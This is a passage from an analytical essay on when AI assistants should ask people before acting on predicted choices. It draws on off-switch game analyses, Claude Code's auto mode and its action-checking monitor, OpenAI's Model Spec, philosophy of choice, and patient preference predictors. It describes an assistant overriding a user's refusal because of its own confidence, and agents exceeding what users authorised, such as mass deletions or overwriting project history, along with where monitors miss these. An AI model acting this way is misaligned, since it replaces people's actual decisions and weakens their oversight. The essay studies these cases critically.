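The 2022 article suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence will correct. Russell's replies work if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's work if it can. Russell is right that the three-goal example builds in the error at the start, but building a set of assumptions that rules nothing out is much harder than asking for one. The systems in the earlier sections all rule out some possibilities, often because nobody thought to include them. The travel assistant's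 records have no column for ear infections, and Cursor's reward for Composer didn't penalize needless questions.

None of those systems reasons about its own shutdown, so step 5 doesn't apply to them. Steps 3 and 4 apply in a modest form. A company turns off the questions when its model's reported confidence is high, whether or not that confidence is justified.

### When the model of the person is wrong

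A system has to calculate the value of asking from its own probabilities. If these are wrong, it will also be wrong about how much it needs to ask.

Suppose the travel assistant is 99% sure that the traveller wants each flight it is about to book, but the traveller no longer likes short flights and the true figure is now 60%. Each booking loses 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), whereas asking first would gain 5.5 (0.6 × 10 − 0.5 for the question). The assistant still calculates that a question is worth only 0.2, so it doesn't ask. Its formula is correct, but its 99% estimate is wrong and, as with the hidden vaccine reminders, it gets no responses that might correct the estimate.

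Even if the assistant asks, it has to decide how far to believe the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always matches what she prefers. But if more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, asking is worse than booking right away. An answer could mislead because the assistant misheard Alice, or because she was lying or deceiving herself.

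The same thing happens to the travel assistant when it is 99% sure and believes that people give the wrong answer 3% of the time. It asks about a flight, and the traveller says no. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The traveller wanted the flight and answered wrongly, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297.
- The traveller didn't want it and answered correctly, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097.

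The first is about three times as likely as the second, so after the refusal the assistant is still about 75% sure that the traveller wants the flight. With these stakes, Horvitz's threshold for acting is 20 / (20 + 10), or 67%, so an assistant that was free to choose would book the flight the traveller had just refused. The refusal probably was a slip if the 99% was justified, but otherwise the assistant has dismissed evidence that could have corrected its estimate.

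Neth distinguishes listening to a person from deferring to them. If the answer is free and the assistant can still choose its own action afterward, listening never lowers the payoff it expects, but it may ignore the answer. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that once answers can mislead, designers have to get the assistant's starting beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that some AI systems might avoid the information altogether, for example if they gave extra weight to the worst possible outcome, such as being misled.

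A company can avoid the 75% calculation by making every refusal final, whatever the assistant predicts. Tang and colleagues' requirement that a system verify permission instead of inferring it is a rule of this kind. Such a rule will sometimes hold the assistant to an answer the traveller gave by mistake, but the traveller can usually correct this by asking again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that their first result depended on the person deciding well. Their counterexample was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch. They then modeled a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In that model, the robot defers if it is unsure enough and the person is reliable enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the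 robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

As a system's forecasts improve, people have to be more reliable for asking them to be worthwhile. In the running example, with no penalty for asking, a system that is 90% sure should ask as long as people answer wrongly less than about 18% of the time. At 99%, the limit is about 2%. Whether a system should ask therefore depends a good deal on how well people decide when asked.

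### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its original default setting was to ask for permission first. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second program reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the reasons for the change.

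Users had approved 97% of the permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign of *habituation*, the tendency to respond less and less to something that recurs. But the approval rate alone can't show that, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a programmer who read each one carefully would also approve 97%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with other prompts as further evidence that people click through those without reading. That may be partly right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way. The 39% does show that users of the same product readily disagree when they have a view on the question.

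By June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and most had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. These users had evidently decided that the questions weren't worth answering.

Anthropic paid for a study of how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automatic check.

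| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers also did no better on the commands the check let through, stopping 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

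The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate didn't change. Habituation could explain the testers' drop, but so could tiredness. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

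Habituation can't explain most of the misses. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before the prompts had much time to become routine. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake could hardly hurt them. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, and may know that the folder an agent wants to delete holds the only copy of something.

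For that reason, the study can't show how much a programmer's private knowledge helps. It resembles the laboratory experiments in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, where the judges had only the cues the experimenter gave them. The six commands that only the testers caught are a poor guide to how many a project's owner would catch.

A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% is best read alongside the share of harmless actions the check blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that share as 0.4% in 10,000 actions from the company's own use of Claude Code. The check is therefore unlikely to have succeeded just by being strict, though the two figures come from different tests and possibly different versions.

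Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than it looks because users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

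Asking is worth much less if people catch bad actions as rarely as the testers did. In the earlier example, the system is 90% sure, and asking a person who decides perfectly is worth 2. If the person always allows good actions but stops only 13.6% of bad ones, asking is worth 2 × 0.136, or about 0.27. That is less than the 0.5 penalty for asking, so the system should act without asking even when it is only 90% sure. At the 5% catch rate late in a session, asking is worth 0.1.

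If habituation causes the decline, each question also makes the next one less useful, an effect that the 0.5 doesn't include. Hospitals worry about alert fatigue for the same reason. A company can ask fewer questions, but it then needs a way to decide which ones to drop.

### A check for harm and a forecast of approval

The travel company dropped the questions whose answers it could predict. Auto mode could have done the same, using a model trained on users' past approvals to let a command through when the user would probably have said yes. Like the hospital filters that learned from dismissals, such a model would have copied people's mistakes. If it had perfectly predicted the choices of the 1,053 testers, it would have let 910 dangerous commands run.

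Anthropic built a different system. According to its engineering post, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do actions covered by narrow rules the user has written. Most other actions go to a language model with a fixed set of instructions, which include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, turning off logging or sending internal data outside the organisation. Users can adjust the rules and list the services they trust. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that favours blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

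The check also covers what the user has authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches", meaning old versions of the code, doesn't authorise a mass deletion. Here the check stands in for the user, but it has to determine whether the user *has* allowed the action in this session, rather than whether they *would* allow it if asked.

Many users wrote broad rules to avoid prompts, such as one allowing every Python script. For a system that predicts users' choices, that rule would be strong evidence that the user will approve the next script. Auto mode sets such rules aside because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

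Departures played a small part in the check's development. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, identified when an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. It used them as examples of overreach to test the check and tune the first stage. Nothing in the design Anthropic describes learns an individual user's habits.

The check missed 17% of those 52 actions, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed set of changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat an earlier approval as covering a similar action later. So the check was weakest at judging consent, the part of its job closest to inferring what a person wants.

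Anthropic says that for anyone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The tester study supports replacing hurried approval with a check for harm. It gives no support for letting a forecast of someone's wishes replace their decision, because it never measured whether the check knew what the testers wanted. Auto mode also continues to ask in some cases. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to manual approval. (Other assistants stop at decision points by design.)

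### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The previous version, *Model Spec* (2025), listed misunderstanding as a source of risk, with the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 adds guidance on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand a person's intentions. It also says models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

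These aims can conflict, as the Spec discusses in a passage that *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in situations the user didn't foresee, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide "as a decision the user has already made".

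The passage is mainly about paternalism, where a model acts on the choice it thinks a wiser version of the user would make. Its wording also fits the travel assistant that books a flight because it is 99% sure of the traveller's choice. The Spec allows automatic booking if the traveller has told the assistant to go ahead without asking, but the assistant can't treat its own confidence as that instruction.

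Mowshowitz reports that the model should check in with a person if it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection, or if a new opportunity has come up that they might want. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. The model should also support human control over itself, including correction and shutdown. The Spec sets this out as a principle, so it doesn't depend on the model calculating that deference is useful. The argument about fully updated deference applies to deference based on such a calculation.

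Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and therefore teach little about difficult cases. Difficult cases matter here because a model that asked whenever a user might conceivably change their mind would produce the stream of prompts that Claude Code's users learned to avoid. The guidance also describes an aim, since OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Cornelißen notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For its always-on agents, called dots, OpenAI adds other safeguards, including rules that users write themselves and a separate check before a dot acts (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

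Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, where the Spec emphasises rules of action. But Anthropic's instructions for auto mode's check are strict rules about what the user wants now. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to start fixing.

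Both companies' rules depend on what the person has actually said or decided, whereas the value of asking depends on how likely the system is to be right. In practice the two will often lead to the same choice about whether to ask, because forecasts are imperfect and some mistakes are serious. They differ when the forecast is perfect. If the system predicts with certainty, and correctly, that the traveller wants the 9 a.m. flight, the value of asking is zero, but under the Spec's wording the traveller still hasn't decided.

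## Whether a correctly predicted choice still needs to be made

A company that wanted to book the traveller's 9 a.m. flight without asking could answer OpenAI with a short argument:

1. A choice matters because it picks what the person prefers.
2. An accurate predictor picks the same thing.
3. So when the predictor is accurate, the person loses nothing if the system acts without waiting for them.

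The argument concerns only correct bookings, so pointing to wrong ones doesn't refute it. But it depends on two unstated assumptions. The first premise has to mean that a choice matters *only* for what it picks, since otherwise the traveller could get the right flight and still lose something. The second premise assumes that the traveller already has a preference for the predictor to match.

### What choosing is good for

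The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts *The Significance of Choice* (1986) with the example of a restaurant menu. The most obvious reason to want to order for oneself is that one will probably enjoy the food more. Scanlon calls this the predictive or instrumental value of choice, because the diner's choice predicts what they will enjoy. This value depends on the diner's condition (one who is drunk, or showing off their French, predicts badly) and on who else could choose, since knowledgeable friends might order better at an exotic restaurant.

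If this were the only value, the company could make a stronger claim than it does. An assistant that knew which meals the diner had enjoyed might choose better than the diner, who should then let it choose.

But choices also have what Scanlon calls *demonstrative value*, which comes from what they show about the person choosing. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though he admits she would be better at picking something she likes, because the gift has a special meaning if it reflects his feelings and the thought he gave it. He also wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better, and he feels this more strongly about his career and where he lives.

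If an assistant correctly predicts which necklace a husband would have bought and orders it, his wife gets the same necklace. It may even reflect his taste and his memory of what she likes, since the assistant learned from his earlier choices. But he didn't spend an evening thinking about her, so the necklace can't show that he did, however accurate the prediction was.

A choice has *symbolic value* when people normally make it for themselves unless they are incompetent, so that losing it implies a low opinion of them. A diner might order for themselves, even if they eat worse as a result, to avoid admitting in public that they know little about food. This value depends on what is usual. People would have little reason to feel insulted if every assistant booked flights unasked, but customers over 75 would have good reason if a company did it only for them, even if every booking was right.

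Demonstrative value can also be negative. Someone might prefer not to choose between a friend and a stranger for a job, so that nobody takes the result as their judgment of the two. Scanlon doesn't regard the list as complete.

So the first premise is false as a general claim, but it is close to true of some choices. A traveller on a routine work trip may want little from choosing a flight except to get the right one. A company will find it hard to know which choices are like this, because people disagree. Some regard a seat-belt law as a real loss of freedom, while Scanlon finds the loss trivial. He therefore thinks moral argument works with rough generalizations, such as that choosing what to wear and whom to live with matters a great deal. A company that sets one rule for all its customers also has to generalize, so it will misjudge some of them.

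### Doors nobody was going to open

When the assistant buys a flight that can't be changed, it also removes the option of taking the noon train, which the traveller was never going to choose. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether losing an option you would not have chosen makes you less free.

Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, retells an exchange between Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall. Bramhall asked if a man is unfree in deciding whether to play tennis when someone has shut the door of the court without his knowledge. Hobbes replied that the door is no impediment until the man wants to play. In the twentieth century, Isaiah Berlin took the opposite view, that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to them, how wide, and where they lead, not merely on whether the one they push will open. *The Meaning and Value of Freedom* explains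 the image as a distinction between having opportunities and using them.

Berlin argues that, on Hobbes's view, a prisoner could become free by no longer wanting to leave. If that is absurd, a person's freedom must also depend on the options they don't want to take.

Pettit expresses the difference in probabilities. For Hobbes, a person choosing between A and B is freer the lower this sum is:

P(A) · P(interference if A) + P(B) · P(interference if B)

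Suppose an AI assistant buys a traveller an unchangeable ticket for the 9 a.m. flight, and there is a 1% chance that the traveller wants the train instead. The chance that the assistant has blocked the option the traveller wants is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If the forecast is certain and correct, this chance is zero, and Hobbes would call the traveller free. Berlin requires the probability of interference to be low for each option separately, and for the train it is still 1, however good the forecast.

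A company could meet Berlin's standard by letting travellers cancel any booking free of charge. Pettit thinks this isn't enough if the company can withdraw the offer whenever it likes, because travellers can then cancel only as long as the company is friendly. If friendliness were enough, people could make themselves free by flattering whoever had power over them, which Pettit finds as absurd as the idea that a prisoner could become free by being content. On his view, interference has to stay unlikely even if the company turns hostile, so the traveller needs a right to cancel that the company can't revoke at will.

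These arguments make it hard to deny that removing an option takes away some freedom, even if the person would never have chosen it, but they don't show how much. If an airline drops a 4 a.m. flight that a traveller would never have taken, the traveller loses some freedom on Berlin's account, but hardly enough to complain about. Pettit also assumes that whoever removes the option does so without permission, so his argument may not apply when a traveller has told the assistant to go ahead.

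### Preferences that don't exist yet

The second premise is harder to defend for choices that people form only by making them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) begins with a story modelled on a British case from 2008. A 12-year-old with heart failure refuses a transplant, knowing she will probably die within months without it, and says she won't change her mind. The real girl, Hannah Jones, did change her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad. Almost any forecaster would have treated her firm statement as the best available evidence of what she would choose.

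Wilkinson and colleagues also discuss the criticism that people often can't tell what they will want until they are in the situation, and that a patient's values may take shape during a conversation with a particular doctor. (A prediction can alter the choice as well, which is a further complication.)

A defender of preempting could accept all of this, because a forecast of how someone's deliberation would end can be correct even if the preference doesn't exist yet. But a system that acts on the forecast early gives the person something they don't yet want. Suppose a student would settle on medicine after two months of visiting hospitals and talking to doctors. If a university correctly predicts this and enrols her on the first day, she has a place on a course she has no view about, and she lacks the reasons that would have kept her going when the course got hard. She could still spend the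 two months thinking, but she would now be deciding whether to give up a place instead of what to study.

People also have preferences about how a decision is made. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) report in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that the philosopher Mainz raised these preferences as an objection to predicting patients' wishes. A traveller may want the 9 a.m. flight and also want to choose it themselves. Even if an assistant predicted every flight correctly, booking it for them would give this traveller less than they wanted.

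The obvious repair is to predict the second preference too, as Earp and colleagues propose for their system. This preserves the second premise but undermines the conclusion, because the system will sometimes correctly predict that the person wants to be asked. Some people will also want to decide for themselves which choices a system may take over, and Scanlon notes that people value "having the choice whether to have the choice" differently. The company can avoid an endless series of predictions by asking the traveller once, in the settings, what they want to decide for themselves.

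### Why people hand choices over

The strongest reply in favour of letting systems act is that delegating a choice is itself a choice, and asking the person once also supports this reply. A diner who asks friends to order for them hasn't lost anything to those friends, and neither has a traveller who tells the assistant to book the usual flight every Monday.

When a traveller has told an assistant to book hotels for them, the assistant may book because it has permission. Its accuracy explains why giving permission was sensible, but doesn't itself justify the booking. The permission is also limited by what the traveller said. Someone who lets an assistant choose hotels for work trips hasn't let it choose one for their honeymoon, however well it could predict their choice.

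A second reply is that attention is scarce. In a later article, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone who is racing to meet a deadline when a software update interrupts, and who clicks "Agree" without reading the pages of terms and conditions. Having the choice did almost nothing for them. The testers who let dangerous commands through in Anthropic's study were in much the same position. If an assistant handled twenty such choices and left its user an hour to think about where to live, the user might well have more say over their life.

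There is good reason for a system to take over choices that people make badly or don't care about, but that reason doesn't extend to choices that are easy to predict. A devout Christian's decision to go to church on Easter Sunday is very easy to predict, yet it may be one of the most important decisions they make that year. A system that took over choices in order of how confidently it could predict them would take over this one early.

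Many choices are also trivial. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, gives the example of a patient who needs one of two very similar antibiotics and may not want to choose between them. Walker argues that even then, the patient may value having the opportunity to choose, though they won't use it. An assistant that makes bookings can easily provide this opportunity by listing what it has booked, with a button to change it, and the traveller doesn't have to spend any time on it.

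It is harder to judge whether choices are trivial when a system makes them over a long period. A traveller might not care about any one seat or hotel but still mind, after a year, that they had chosen none of them.

### One button left to press

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) provides a little evidence on how such losses build up. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone that flew itself. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each, the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind, and the person had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once. A simulated AI greyed out those it didn't recommend, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the person's group. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and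 the AI never greyed it out.

People with one option saved the drone more often and responded faster than the other groups, as one would expect when the only working button is the correct one. They also felt less autonomous than the other groups and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The groups didn't differ clearly in motivation.

People with one option scored lower on autonomy than people with six, and the gap widened with practice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the fitted gap was 0.45 points after the first video and 0.88 after the ninth. For meaningfulness, it grew from 0.31 to 0.71. The main difference was between having one option and having more than one. A designer of such a tool could therefore hide four bad options out of six and leave people feeling about as free as before, though in this study that didn't clearly improve their decisions overall.

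The autonomy result partly reflects the wording of the questions. One asked whether people were so restricted that they could hardly make their own decisions, and a person with only one working button who agreed was just reporting that the screen allowed no choice. The drop in meaningfulness is more informative, because nothing on the screen made the work less important. In the groups that had a choice, people who felt more autonomous also chose better, but doing well may have made them feel autonomous.

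The AI in this experiment picked the action that would work without predicting what the person would have chosen, so the study tests preempting only indirectly. It does show that people lost something even as they got better results, which contradicts the first premise if feelings about one's work count. Whether that loss matters is a separate question, and most people would accept it if a drone were about to crash.

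People may also try to regain a choice they have lost. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence the outcome. A bank that counted overrides would have missed their disagreement, because they expressed it by changing the data.

### Foreseen, watched or replaced

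A famous thought experiment about moral responsibility separates a forecast from what someone does with it. This distinction helps in considering whether a person still has a choice for the system to take away if a perfect forecast leaves them only one possible course.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones will decide against it, he will force Jones to do it, by a threat, a potion or direct control of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what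 happened.

Frankfurt explains in a footnote how Black could know what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way, and never when he was about to decide the other. Such a prediction requires some connection between the twitch and the decision, but it doesn't require everything Jones does to follow inevitably from the distant past.

In each of three cases, the forecast is correct and the traveller takes the 9 a.m. flight. In the first, a friend who knows the traveller well writes "9 a.m. flight" on a piece of paper and says nothing, and the traveller books it. In the second, an assistant lets the traveller book but is ready to switch the booking if they are about to pick anything else. In the third, the assistant books the flight before the traveller has thought about it.

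| | Who decides on the flight | Was the train open to the traveller? | Did the traveller choose the flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend foresees it | The traveller | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant stands ready to switch | The traveller | No | Yes |
| The assistant books first | The assistant | Only if they can cancel | No |

The traveller loses nothing by having the choice predicted. The friend's note has no effect on the booking, and people who know each other well make such predictions all the time.

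Being watched removes the traveller's other options, so on Berlin's account they are less free, even though they never notice. Frankfurt would still hold them responsible for the choice, which is compatible with their being less free. Pettit himself notes that a person who doesn't want to go through a locked door may still be responsible for staying.

Frankfurt's argument doesn't extend to the assistant that books before the traveller decides. Jones's choice was predictable, but he is still responsible for it because he made it himself, for his own reasons. The traveller hasn't made a choice. The difference is clearest when the act is bad. If an assistant sends a cruel email that its user would certainly have sent, the user didn't send it, though they may have a cruel streak and may have been careless in setting up the assistant.

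Philosophers still dispute the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains that the principle fits ordinary judgement well, since people stop blaming a boy who stole a lunch once they learn that a bully forced him. Frankfurt's supporters can answer that people excused in this way usually lack something else too, such as control over their own impulses. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes another objection to the example, which is that Jones still had a small alternative. Black has to wait for a sign that Jones is about to refuse, and Jones could have given that sign.

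Systems that act on early signs of a choice may act before the person has decided. A traveller whose cursor rests on the noon train may be about to book it or to decide against it. If an assistant intervenes at that moment, it is responding to a hesitation, and nobody will know what the traveller would have decided.

### Patients who can't say what they want

The most developed real-world debate about acting on predicted choices is in medicine. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when one comes up. Few have left instructions, so a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, has to work out what the patient would have chosen.

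Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. Researchers test this by describing a medical situation to a healthy person, asking what treatment they would want, and having a relative guess the answer. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which relatives guessed wrong in around a third of cases. Earp and colleagues say relatives do only slightly better than chance when it isn't clear which treatment is medically best, and those are the cases in which the patient's wishes matter most. Deciding for a patient also leaves many relatives with lasting guilt and doubt.

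In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. Rid and Wendler suggested that this prediction could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, determine the treatment unless a surrogate objected, or determine it unless there was a compelling reason to think the prediction was wrong about this patient.

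Critics objected that such a decision wouldn't rest on the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Suppose a survey finds that most young women of her background would refuse it. That finding makes it more likely that she would refuse too, but she wouldn't have given it as her reason.

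Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Relatives and doctors could ask it what she would want. It might predict that this woman would choose to continue, though most women like her would not. It would also estimate how strongly she held the preference and how much say she would want her family to have.

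Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, replied that a language model can't understand a patient's reasoning, because that takes a shared history with the patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives three answers. First, relatives who want to respect a grandfather's wishes are better off knowing that he would refuse treatment in a long coma, even if nobody knows why. Second, surrogates have that shared history and still guess wrong much of the time. Third, a model can offer reasons for people to check, such as a 1990 email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

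The first two answers are persuasive about prediction. The third is weaker because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its forecast. If the email is what matters, the relatives could read it themselves.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for personalised patient preference predictors (P4s). If the patient's messages contain evidence of what they wanted, people should look at that evidence directly, because training a model on it removes who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and present the result in the patient's own style. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and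 source, to the relatives and doctors who decide.

The dilemma leaves out the case of a patient who has never mentioned life support but has made a hundred remarks about independence, pain and family, each of them weak evidence. Together they could be strong evidence, and the research on models of judges gives some reason to think that a formula would combine them more consistently than an anxious relative would. Even so, the search tool has the advantage of letting people see how strong the evidence is.

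Starke and Jox have since helped build an early predictor of this kind themselves. Earp and colleagues report that it is up to 70.6% accurate, which is about the same as typical estimates for surrogates or a little better. They also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani objects that this model was given the interview transcript, whereas the proposed predictor would have to learn from years of messages through training.

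Nobody can check a prediction about a real patient with much confidence, because the patient can't answer, may die, and may see things differently after recovering. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that it applies equally to surrogates' predictions. They reject one group of critics' demand for certainty from a predictor and suggest comparing the available methods instead.

Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's advance instruction above even a highly accurate prediction of their choice. One reason is that an instruction is better evidence. The other comes from Buchanan and Brock, who argue that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". By writing one, a patient decides something, as a person does by signing a contract, whereas a prediction, however accurate, is only an estimate of what they would have decided. Funer and Hempeler would therefore put as much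 effort into helping people write such instructions as into predicting what they would have written.

The predictor's defenders largely agree. Funer and Hempeler quote a reply in which Earp and colleagues say that respect for autonomy is "not simply reducible to mere preference satisfaction". So the leading advocates of predicting patients' choices reject the first premise of the argument for preempting. They can still defend their predictor because asking has no value when the patient is unconscious and can't answer. The alternative is a relative's guess, so the patient gains if the predictor is more accurate.

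The traveller is awake, so the travel assistant can ask for their actual decision instead of relying on its forecast. Wilkinson and colleagues say that doctors should follow the wishes of an adult who has capacity, because that adult can still decide, and use prediction when the adult has lost capacity. A surgeon with a perfect forecast that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. If the patient is only sedated and the operation can wait until morning, the surgeon should usually wait and ask then.

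These predictors are also useful while people can still decide. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that the system could draft a person's advance directive for that person to correct and approve. The prediction saves most of the work, and the person's approval makes the document theirs. A travel assistant works the same way when it lays out a full itinerary for the user to approve with one tap.

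### The usual, a ballot and a proposal

A regular customer sits down in a café, and the waiter brings the usual eggs and coffee without asking. The argument for preempting a choice is strong here, because people want little from a choice of breakfast except the right breakfast, and many like being known. By contentedly eating the eggs for years, the customer has come close to telling the waiter to bring them. The customer can still send them back, so the waiter is in effect making a proposal, which the customer accepts by eating. The argument would be weaker if the waiter charged for the eggs even when the customer wanted toast, because the customer could no longer freely refuse. It would also be weaker if the waiter bought a profile of a first-time visitor and used it to bring the right breakfast. The prediction would be just as accurate, but the visitor would have given no permission for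 it to be acted on.

Suppose an election authority holds a profile of every adult, correctly predicts whether each would vote and for whom, and announces the result without opening the polling stations. The winner is the one the voters would have picked. But a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so for most people the main benefit of voting can't be getting the winner they prefer. Many want to take part or show where they stand, which a profile can't do for them. A ballot is also performative in Buchanan and Brock's sense, because it helps give someone an office, whereas a forecast only estimates who would have received it.

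Whoever ran the profiles would be a doorkeeper of the kind Pettit describes, with power over the result even if they never abused it. Only an election could show that the predictions were still correct. Not holding one would be the most serious case of censored feedback, because people who might want to vote out the government would have no way to prove that they had changed their minds. Some countries allow proxy voting, but the voter has to appoint the proxy.

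In the last case, a woman's assistant receives a message from her partner proposing marriage while she is asleep. It correctly predicts, with certainty, that she would accept, and it replies "yes". She is delighted in the morning, but she isn't engaged until she says yes herself, because accepting means making a promise, and a correct prediction that someone will promise is not a promise. Her friends may have known for months what she would say, but her answer still counts. If her family had been ready to stop her from refusing, she might still have meant her yes, though her partner would have reason to want to know about it.

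Even here, she can delegate. If she told her sister before a month at sea, "If he asks while I'm away, say yes", the sister's answer would count as hers. An assistant could deliver that answer just as well without predicting anything.

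## Recommender systems and predictions that change people

Forecasts often determine what people see, and what people see can change what they want. The argument for preempting leaves out this effect by treating a person's preferences as fixed. If the travel assistant lists the 9 a.m. flight first every week, the traveller may get used to early starts and stop looking at trains. Departures from the assistant's predictions could then fall from 100 in 1,000 to 50 even if the assistant had learned nothing.

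Recommender systems choose which articles, videos or posts to show someone. If a company scores a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the predictions improved or because the users became easier to predict, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes. In the second case, the recommender may have changed its users' interests or driven away the users it predicted badly. A system can also change its own data in welcome ways, as when a collision warning helps drivers avoid the crash it predicted.

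A company could partly separate the two explanations by testing an unchanged old copy of its model on new choices. If the old copy has become more accurate, the improvement must have come from the people or their circumstances.

### Forecasts that help make themselves true

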